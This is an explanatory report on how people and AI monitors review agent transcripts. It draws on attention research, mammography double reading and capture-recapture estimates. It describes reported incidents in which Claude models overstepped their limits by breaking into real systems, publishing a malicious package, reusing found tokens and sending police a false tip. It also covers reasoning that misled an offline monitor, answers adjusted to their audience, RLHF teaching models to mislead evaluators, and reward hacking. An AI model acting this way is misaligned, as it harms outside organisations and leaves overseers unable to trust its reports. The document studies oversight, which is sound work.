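Giving reviewers more time may not help them notice much more. In an online experiment in *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019), people counted how often moving shapes bounced off the edges of a display while an unexpected cross drifted past. About 44% noticed the cross when it was visible for 5 seconds and 38% when it was visible for 2.7 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared. Two larger experiments also found that longer exposure made little difference, although some earlier studies had found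 that it mattered. The result is a reason to doubt that rereading a transcript with the same question in mind will reveal much, though watching shapes for a few seconds is very different from reading for an hour.

### When the agent explains itself

A reviewer can also notice an action and accept the agent's bad explanation for it. Anthropic's review of three security incidents is an example.

The company had been testing Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of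 them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). The models had mostly written that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic considered arguably a reasonable belief, but it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

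The reviewers had found the important passage, so the difficulty was in the decision rather than the search. The July report quotes Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and describes how the model then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic withdrew this reading on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

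### What the tests added to reading

The new assessment still relied heavily on reading the transcripts, but it also tested the models' explanations. In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps, called it simulated in 72%, and not addressed the question in the rest. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model often did not address. But it suggests that the model could recognise the evidence as real and that the context of the task affected its interpretation.

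Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. A reviewer reading a transcript can see that a model gave a reason and then acted, but not whether it would have acted without that reason. If Mythos 5 published the package because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to continue.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
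|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of about 11%, but continued just as often |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Still acted against the target in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
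| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23%, mostly by just reading pages or data |
| Internal research model | None; re-run from the point where it had stopped | Backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% |

The results suggest that incidents that had looked similar had different causes. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour when it was certain that the internet was real, but not when it only believed that it might be. Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

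The last row also makes one of the July report's more hopeful points less reassuring. The most recent of the three models had stopped by itself, but Anthropic now thinks this may have been luck. A reviewer who reads one transcript sees only one of the things the model might have done, and can't tell how typical it was.

These tests have weaknesses too. Anthropic warns that edited transcripts may look unnatural to the model, and that a model may keep behaving badly partly because the transcript already contains bad behaviour. Other models graded most of the results. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, so the tests don't show that the model was lying. But a configuration mistake can't fully explain its behaviour, because it also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, where Anthropic reports that the internet access was deliberate.

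Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Removing the reasoning isn't always better, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Human reviewers could read the actions and results first, decide what they think happened, and then read the agent's reasons. Anthropic tested a model monitor, so it isn't clear how much this would help people.

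### Training that rewards convincing answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can make the model's mistakes harder for people to catch. When the reward was an imperfect measure of correctness, the model learned to persuade human evaluators even if its answer was wrong.

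For comparison, the researchers trained a model by rewarding it only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell, so their approval evidently depended on more than correctness. On the question-answering task, they tended to say they were unsure because the model's explanations were often unconvincing.

The later evidence doesn't establish that the Mythos 5 incident has the same explanation. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for several models, most commonly the argument that the tests wouldn't check something. These rates didn't rise during training, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding the behaviour. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

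Mythos 5 showed some sign of adjusting its answers to its audience. When Anthropic interrupted the run and asked about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, or 27% when told that its answer was a private note. Anthropic describes this effect as not large, but it means that asking an agent to explain itself is not an independent check on its reasoning.

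In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so a reviewer who accepted that as an excuse would have excused all of them. The models were right that these exercises were fake, which makes it hard to know how they would behave if they mistook a real situation for a fake one.

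### Checklist or open reading?

Reviewers can check a transcript against a list of problems, or they can read it without one and report anything that seems wrong (open reading). Checklists should help reviewers catch known problems, but they could also make them less likely to notice anything else.

The best evidence here for checklists is that 66% of radiologists missed the breast mass when they were marking nodules, but 3% missed it when it was on a list. Radiologists already work somewhat like this, as *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that they train to find problems other than the main one and may have specific search strategies for them. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends checklists and a consistent search strategy to reduce misses from inattention, but a recommendation doesn't show that they work. The checklists that failed to help people reading code were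 fairly general, whereas the radiologists' list named the exact abnormality.

The same study can also support open reading. Its instruction to mark all lung nodules was effectively a one-item checklist, and most people who followed it missed a large tumour. A list helps only if its author has thought of the problem. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A list based on its earlier tests might therefore not have covered what happened.

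Hults and colleagues describe an experiment that favours open reading more directly. Surgeons watched a video of an operation, and some had to count the movements of two instruments. Only 8% of those counting noticed a stray swab near the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those just watching. But more than half of those just watching still missed it, and most of the doctors who read the radiology reports didn't mention the misplaced eye result, although they were free to mention any abnormality.

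A narrow focus doesn't always make reviewers miss problems elsewhere. In another study in the same review, radiologists examined abdominal scans after learning whether each patient was donating a kidney or part of their liver. They were told to report anything of concern, which may be why they found about as many abnormalities in the other organ as in the one being donated. Overall, though, they found only 44% of the abnormalities.

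The better choice depends on how many problems are of a kind that the team has thought of. Suppose that reviewers with a checklist find 80% of the listed kinds of problem and 20% of other kinds, while open readers find 60% of both. These rates are invented, but the direction of the difference is plausible. For the 20 problems in the running example, the results would be:

| Problems in the set | Found with a checklist | Found by open reading |
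|---|---|---|
| 15 listed, 5 unlisted | 12 + 1 = 13 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 10 listed, 10 unlisted | 8 + 2 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

At these rates, open reading finds more problems than a checklist when more than a third of all problems are unlisted. A team that uses only a checklist can't easily estimate that share, because it finds so few of the unlisted problems. Finding an unlisted problem is also more valuable, since the team can add it to the list and look for it in every other transcript.

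Reviewers can read transcripts both openly and with a list of behaviours to look for. It seems sensible to read openly first, before the list shapes what they notice, though this order is a guess based on the attention experiments. Reading everything twice would take a lot of time, so reviewers could read only some transcripts openly and use the list on all of them.

Checklist wording could also help with misleading explanations. To answer "Did the agent knowingly attack a real system?", a reviewer has to judge what the agent believed, and might well have answered no for Mythos 5 in July. The answer to "Did the agent affect anything outside the test environment?" is yes for all three incidents, whatever the agent believed.

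## What a second reviewer adds

A team that worries about misses can have two people read every transcript. If the first finds 75% of the problems and the second finds 75% of those the first missed, together they find

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.94

or 94%. In the running example, that is about 19 of the 20 problems instead of 15. The calculation treats the reviewers' errors as independent, which means that the second reviewer is as likely to find a problem the first missed as one the first found. Usually the second does worse on the first's misses. If the second catches only 40% of them, the pair reaches 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 85%, which is 17 of the 20.

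At 5.5 minutes per transcript, the second reading takes another 920 hours, or about 460 hours for each of the two extra problems. The first reviewer needed about 61 hours for each problem found.

### Why reviewers miss the same problems

Some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose 12 of the 20 are so obvious that any reviewer finds them, and each reviewer has a three-in-eight chance of finding each of the other eight. One reviewer finds 15 on average. Even if two reviewers never meet, everything the first misses is a hard problem, so the second catches only three eighths of those on average, and the pair finds about 17. A third would bring the total to about 18, whereas three reviewers with independent errors would find nearly all 20. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite an experiment on code in which two inspectors did better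 than one, but four did little better than two.

Reviewers on the same team also share training and instructions. If the team's guidance treats skipping a broken test as routine maintenance, both reviewers will accept line 9 of the invented transcript. An agent's plausible explanation can also persuade both of them. A second reviewer is more useful for catching slips, such as a wrong key press or a moment of inattention, because two people rarely slip in the same place.

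Part of the benefit of a second reviewer comes from the extra reading time. Under the random-search formula, one person who reads for twice as long also raises the chance of finding a problem from 75% to 94%. A second person helps more than extra time when the first read the relevant passage but misjudged it, unless both judge in the same way.

### Combining two verdicts

When two reviewers disagree, the team needs a rule. It can report a transcript if either reviewer flags it, report it only if both do, or ask a third person to decide. The table applies each rule to the 10,000 transcripts, assuming that every reviewer has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The middle column also assumes that the second reviewer catches 40% of what the first one misses.

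| Rule | Problems caught, independent errors | Problems caught, overlapping errors | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 15 | 499 |
| Either flags | 18.8 | 17 | 973 |
| Both flag | 11.3 | 13 | 25 |
| A third decides | 16.9 | 16 | 72 |

Requiring both reviewers to flag an issue removes nearly all the false alarms, but it catches fewer problems than one reviewer would. The loss is slightly smaller when the two reviewers tend to find the same problems.

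Adding a third reviewer looks attractive because it catches more problems than one reviewer would, with far fewer false alarms, and the third reviewer reads only the 950 or so disputed transcripts. However, the estimate of 72 false alarms is optimistic, because a reviewer is more likely than average to flag a harmless transcript that another reviewer has already flagged.

In the signal detection model, a single reviewer who relaxed their criterion until they raised 973 false alarms would catch about 85% of the problems without a second reading, the same share as accepting either flag from the pair with overlapping errors. This comparison slightly understates the pair's performance, because the two reviewers would probably raise some of the same false alarms and so have fewer than 973 in total. A team whose reviewers mostly misjudge problems they have seen, rather than overlook them, should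 try a more lenient criterion before adding a second reviewer.

### Double reading of mammograms

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that having two readers for each mammogram is standard in Europe, while one is the norm in the United States. The European programmes have therefore produced a lot of data on what the second reader finds.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each screening without knowing the other's verdict, and the programme recalled a woman if either wanted to. The first readers found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. The second readers added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer.

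Researchers estimate how many cancers both readers missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The table uses these counts where available. The English figures come from *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) and cover 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports averages for 28 pairings of eight radiologists.

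| Study | Rule for disagreements | First reader or single reader | Pair | Share of misses the second reader caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen and colleagues | Recall if either flags | 71% | 81% | 33% |
| Cooper and colleagues | A third reader or a group decides | 74% | 81% | 27% |
| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | Discuss and agree | 64% | 69% | 13% |

If the two readers' errors were independent, the English pairs would have found 94% of the cancers. The gap between that figure and the share they actually found exaggerates how much the readers' errors overlap, because some interval cancers weren't visible at screening. The skipped test is visible in the transcript, so a second transcript reviewer might catch a larger share of the first's misses than a second reader does in cancer screening.

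Two radiologists can also both miss a cancer that is visible on the images. In the Dutch programme, the staff who took the images noted which women they would recall, and the radiologists could see these notes. A supervising radiologist later reviewed the cases in which both radiologists had overruled a note, and recalled 22 women, six of whom had cancer.

The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. Discussion also led one pair to decide against recalling a woman whose cancer the first reader had flagged.

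English data support using a third person to settle disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After the disagreements were settled, the recall rate was 4.08%, lower than for the first readers alone. Yet 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected had been flagged only by the second reader. These tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so detecting them may be worth less on average than detecting the others.

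### Pairs who screen abstracts

A second reader helped much more in the abstract-screening experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues. Single readers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed under 3%, so the second reader caught about 80% of what the first had missed. If the two readers' errors had been fully independent, pairs would have missed just under 2%. Adding the second reader also raised the false alarm rate from 21% to 31%.

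One reason for the difference from mammography may be that people miss abstracts largely by chance, through haste or a misread rule. Another possible reason is that the answer key left out any study that the original reviewers had overlooked. This excludes some of the studies that everyone misses, whereas the mammography figures count interval cancers, including some that nobody could have found. The benefit of a second transcript reviewer plausibly lies between the two results.

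Adding a second reader can more than double the hours of work. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites an estimate that one reader takes about 60% less time than two, so 920 hours of transcript reading would become 2,300 with a second reader. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the misses would change. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one analysis in which relying on a single reader substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed nothing.

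### Do people check less carefully in pairs?

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when sharing it with others. It would make a second reviewer less valuable even if the two reviewers' abilities were independent.

The clearest case comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. People who worked in pairs and expected only a team score each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, a pair found no more than one person did. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they no longer slacked off in pairs, and pairs did better than individuals.

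Those pairs worked at the same time, but transcript reviewers would more likely read one after the other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested sequential inspection by having people search for a letter E in images resembling mammograms. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Their computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined the first and second inspectors' results afterwards.

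Inspectors who couldn't see each other's marks showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%. The two inspectors in each pair individually found 50% and 46% on average, although these rates didn't differ significantly from 40%. Pairs with those rates would find 73% if their errors were independent, so both inspectors missed the same target only slightly more often than expected by chance. The targets were all the same letter, so probably few were hard for everyone.

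In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were always right for the first three quarters of the images, and then they stopped.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector, shown marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Targets found after the marks stopped | 36% | 44% | 34% |

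Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. But they didn't search significantly less than people working alone, and the differences in targets found could be due to chance. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew someone would see their work.

Earlier studies that Cymek describes found stronger effects. In one, people checking a document for errors spent less time and missed more of them if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. In another, people did quality control alongside two other tasks, and second inspectors put in considerably less effort when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. Neither that study nor one on materials testing found that people put in less effort just because another check would follow. The larger risk seems to be that a second reviewer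 relaxes after seeing good work from the first.

### Hiding the first verdict

Blind reading, in which the second reviewer doesn't see the first verdict, should reduce that risk. It also prevents the second reviewer from simply agreeing with the first.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often second readers agreed with first readers in the English screening data. For women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the verdict and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second wanted a recall about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing a recall verdict therefore seems to have made second readers more willing to recall, but seeing an all-clear didn't make them noticeably more willing to clear a case.

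This fits the overall results, in which blind reading led to slightly fewer unnecessary recalls and no clear change in cancers detected. An earlier Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit, with blind reading detecting 83% of cancers and non-blind reading 76%. That programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so an independent second opinion could lead directly to more detected cancers, but also to more false alarms.

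Neither comparison was randomised. In the English data, the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind. They had no earlier verdict to copy, so some of the difference must have another cause, such as more experienced staff at the centres that used blind reading.

Blind reading seems the better default for transcripts because hiding the first reviewer's verdict takes almost no effort. The review software should also hide that reviewer's comments and highlights, and it should prevent second reviewers from switching the blinding off, which second readers could do in the English system.

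### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two blind readings also give a rough estimate of how many problems remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark and release them, then catch another group. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch must have included most of the deer.

In transcript review, the first reviewer's confirmed problems correspond to the marked deer. Suppose the first reviewer finds 15 problems and the second finds 14, including 12 that the first also found.

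| | Second found | Second missed |
|---|---|---|
| First found | 12 | 3 |
| First missed | 2 | unknown |

The second reviewer found 12 of the first's 15, or 80%. If that reviewer also found 80% of all the problems, then 14 is 80% of the total:

estimated total = (15 × 14) ÷ 12 = 17.5

The reviewers have found 17 different problems out of an estimated total of about 17.5, which implies that only half a problem is left to find. Chapman's correction for small numbers, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, also gives about 17.5.

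But the true total in the running example is 20, and both reviewers missed three of the problems. The second reviewer found 80% of the problems the first had found but only 2 of the other 5, so 70% overall. The formula applies the 80% rate to all the problems, although the ones the first reviewer found were easier on average. Positively correlated errors always lower the estimate in this way.

The English mammograms give a more extreme result. In the blind readings, first readers detected 3,066 cancers and second readers 3,226, including 2,937 that both detected. The formula gives a total of about 3,368, only 13 more than the pairs of readers detected. Doctors diagnosed another 768 cancers within three years. Many of those may not have been visible at the screening, but probably more than 13 were.

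*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of capture-recapture on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Even the version preferred for three inspectors typically gave estimates 27% too low. Versions that allow for some defects being harder to find did best with four or more inspectors, but few teams will want four people to read every transcript.

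The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on deleted files and the other on false claims of success, they will find few of the same problems even if each does very well. If they find none of the same problems, the basic formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. They suggest dividing the number of problems found by the estimated total, and inspecting again if the result is below a target. In their simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions than never inspecting again. In the transcript example, the reviewers appear to have found 97% of the problems (17 of an estimated 17.5), but they have really found 85%. A team with a target of 80% would be right to stop, but a team with a target of 90% would stop too soon.

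## What AI screening before human review changes

In AI screening, a model reads the transcripts first and passes some of them on to people. This saves a great deal of reading, and for the largest collections there is no realistic alternative. But people who see only what the model flags can't catch problems in the transcripts it fails to flag, whereas a second reviewer of the same transcripts can add problems the first one missed.

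### The arithmetic of two stages

The team finds a problem only if the screen passes it on and a person then reports it. If the screen passes on 90% of problems and people detect 75% of those they receive, the share found is

0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675

or 67.5%. In the running example, that is 13 or 14 of the 20 problems, compared with 15 if people read everything.

Suppose the screen also flags 5% of the harmless transcripts. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of problem transcripts at that false alarm rate, so this screen is good but plausible. The table also shows the same screen with a stricter and a more lenient criterion, with d′ held at about 2.9. People spend 5.5 minutes on each transcript they receive.

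| Screen | Problems passed on | Transcripts for people to read | Share with a problem | Hours of reading | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 920 | 15 |
| Strict (1% false alarms) | 14.5 | 114 | 13% | 10 | 10.9 |
| As assumed (5%) | 18 | 517 | 3.5% | 47 | 13.5 |
| Lenient (20%) | 19.6 | 2,016 | 1% | 185 | 14.7 |

With the lenient setting, reviewers find almost as many problems as they would by reading every transcript, in a fifth of the time. At the 5% setting, reviewers who wrongly report 5% of the harmless transcripts they read raise about 25 false alarms instead of 499, so about 35% of their reports are correct instead of 3%.

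A team could spend some of the saved time reading the flagged transcripts more carefully. Under the random-search formula with a T of 4 minutes, people who spend 7.2 minutes on each of the 517 transcripts find 15 problems, as many as in the full reading, in 62 hours. At 12 minutes each, they find 17 in about 103 hours. They can't find more than 18 however long they read, and they will find fewer if they misjudge some of the problems they reach.

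Reviewers may also be more alert, because problems are more common among the flagged transcripts. This probably helps only a little when 3.5% of those transcripts have problems, because people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed 19% of tools even when 10% of displays had one.

These calculations assume that the screen's errors are unrelated to people's. The team still finds 15 problems if people would have missed the two that the screen drops, but only 13 if people would have caught both. Overlap in missed problems therefore makes a screen less harmful, even though it makes a second reviewer less useful. Overlap doesn't help with false alarms, though, because a harmless transcript that the model flags may well look suspicious to a person too.

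If an AI screen judges each action separately with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless run of 2,000 actions has an 86% chance of at least one flag. Runs can be this long, as one of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company had over 2,000 actions. A team using such a screen needs a rule for combining the flags, such as a second filter, or people will end up reading nearly all the long transcripts.

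### A search that left out a batch

Anthropic has published the largest searches. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own cybersecurity tests. It searched 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, involving six runs, on the second day of the search. People would have needed about 12,900 hours to read all 141,006 runs at 5.5 minutes each.

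To get through so many transcripts quickly, Anthropic used an agentic search, in which a model chooses what to look up instead of reading everything in order. The search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR's outside investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems.

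This was a failure of coverage. Nobody had read the January transcript and overlooked the attack, so better-trained or better-rested reviewers would not have helped. The two-stage formula needs another term:

detection rate = (share of problems in the transcripts searched) × (share the screen passes on) × (share people report)

The July search covered six of the seven runs now known to belong to these incidents, or 86%. If a team's search covers 86% of problems and the other two rates are 90% and 75%, the team finds 58% of them. Testing the screen on transcripts with known answers wouldn't reveal the missing batch, because such a test measures only the other two rates.

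After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million selected transcripts, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case as severe.

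Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage also targeted only one kind of problem. An agent that deletes a folder on its own machine may leave no web address in the transcript, so the search provides little evidence about how often that happened.

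Even a very accurate second stage can produce a lot of work for human reviewers at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, reviewers would have 9,200 false alarms to check, which would take about 840 hours at the usual 5.5 minutes per transcript.

Much smaller collections can also be too large for people to read. AISI's study of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises used transcripts to check whether test scores were misleading, for example because an agent had failed by refusing to try. The transcripts were often as long as a novel. If they averaged 45,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need about 20,000 hours to read them all, or ten years of full-time work.

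### How long the October cases took to surface

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, which it considers much less severe than the earlier incidents. They fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on a web tool.

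*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how the search reached these cases. Anthropic first searched cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then also searched tests that were meant to have internet access, and later looked for milder problems too. It has since moved on to lower-risk transcripts, its own staff's use of Claude and training environments with internet access.

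Most of the cases in the report came from ordinary work. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was assigned a scientific analysis using a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, the model obtained some of the server's code and used a flaw in it to run the calculation there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. Even an effective search would have missed both cases if it had covered only hacking tests.

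Anthropic withheld many details at the request of the organisations involved, so most of the delays are hard to judge. The clearest dates are for a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

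| Action | Date | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | After Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August |
| Earliest of the incidents reported in July | April 2026 | July 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | Police learned of it on October 7 |

A team can't rely on outsiders to report what its review misses. The police went 81 days without knowing about the tip, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. That prevented harm, but it also meant that no officer saw the tip and complained. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The operator of one link-shortening service did contact Anthropic about the traffic, but Park reports that Anthropic had already found the behaviour itself.

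Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone searched the relevant transcripts. Until the summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, by machine and after the tests had finished, although it monitored some high-risk tests live. A problem outside the sample could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Different screens miss different things

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. One monitor was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to block each action before it happens. Another was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and is mainly meant to catch sabotage.

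| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably because the model wrote about the harm |

Auto mode and the offline monitor would each have caught two of the three incidents, and together they would have caught all three. Auto mode may have done poorly on the last incident because its instructions tell it not to block the hacking that an exercise is supposed to involve. The offline monitor's miss shows that a model's stated reasoning can mislead an AI screen as well as a human reviewer.

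Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous hacking flagged all three incidents, but they would be useless as a screen for these tests because they would flag nearly every hacking exercise, harmless or not. The instructions asked the model to hack something, which was enough to trigger the classifiers. They flagged over 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic therefore leaves the classifiers off during such tests.

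Three incidents are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that adding a different kind of screen could help more than adding another of the same kind. Similarly, a second reviewer helps most when they make different errors from the first. Each extra screen also adds false alarms.

### When the answer key is wrong

METR's MALT is one of the few public collections of agent transcripts made to measure how often a screen catches problems. It includes problem behaviour that arose naturally and examples that METR prompted the agents to produce.

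The answers in such a collection come largely from people, who miss some problems. If a monitor finds a problem that they missed, the scoring counts it as a false alarm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 transcripts contain a problem and that people have found 150 of them, with no false alarms. A monitor that flags only those 150 gets a perfect score. A monitor that correctly flags all 200 also has a measured detection rate of 100%, but its measured false alarm rate is 5.9%, because 50 of the 850 transcripts labelled harmless count against it. To meet a fixed limit of 5%, it would have to drop some of its correct flags.

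An estimated 6% of the labels on MALT's unreviewed transcripts are wrong. That matters little when comparing a poor monitor with a good one, but it can hide the difference between two very good ones. Wrong labels can also make the worse monitor score higher. A monitor that works like the automated classification behind some of METR's examples could do better on MALT than on problems nobody has found yet.

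Having an expert recheck every case where the monitor and the label disagree can correct alarms that were unfairly counted as false, but it leaves out any problem that both missed. The study of merger documents had the same weakness.

When reference labels are made this carefully, models can outperform people. In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) used language models to label harmful behaviour in scenes from text adventure games. GPT-4's labels agreed with a more carefully made reference set better than the human annotators' labels did. The scenes were short, so this mostly tested judging behaviour rather than finding it, and the annotators weren't specialists in reviewing agents. But GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

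Many teams check an AI screen by reading some of its verdicts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, models judged coding sessions against written rubrics, and researchers checked the verdicts by hand. Anthropic had a model score biased reasoning from 1 to 10 in simulated tests, and reports that the scores seemed well calibrated when people read individual transcripts.

Such checks are good at exposing a badly worded rubric. If the rules treat every skipped test as cheating, a person who reads a few flagged sessions will notice. The checks are much worse at finding rare misses. In the running example, the screen misses two problems among 9,483 unflagged transcripts, so someone who read 200 of those at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding either. A check that finds no misses may therefore be very weak evidence that the screen caught everything.

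### Trusting the screen too much or too little

Reviewers who know that an AI has flagged a transcript before they read it may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when the evidence points the other way.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

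| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table compares ratings after right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong more often than a good system's would be, though frequent errors might make people more suspicious.

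In a two-stage review, this bias would mostly produce false alarms, because people see only transcripts that the screen has flagged. It could also cause misses if the flag comes with a reason. A reviewer who receives a transcript marked "skipped test on line 9" might check line 9, agree, and not read the rest. The bias would be more harmful if people also saw transcripts that the screen had cleared, because they might approve those cleared by mistake.

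Reviewers can also dismiss a screen's correct flags. This happened at Anthropic with training environments, the tasks and software in which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations were also appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of them. It has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

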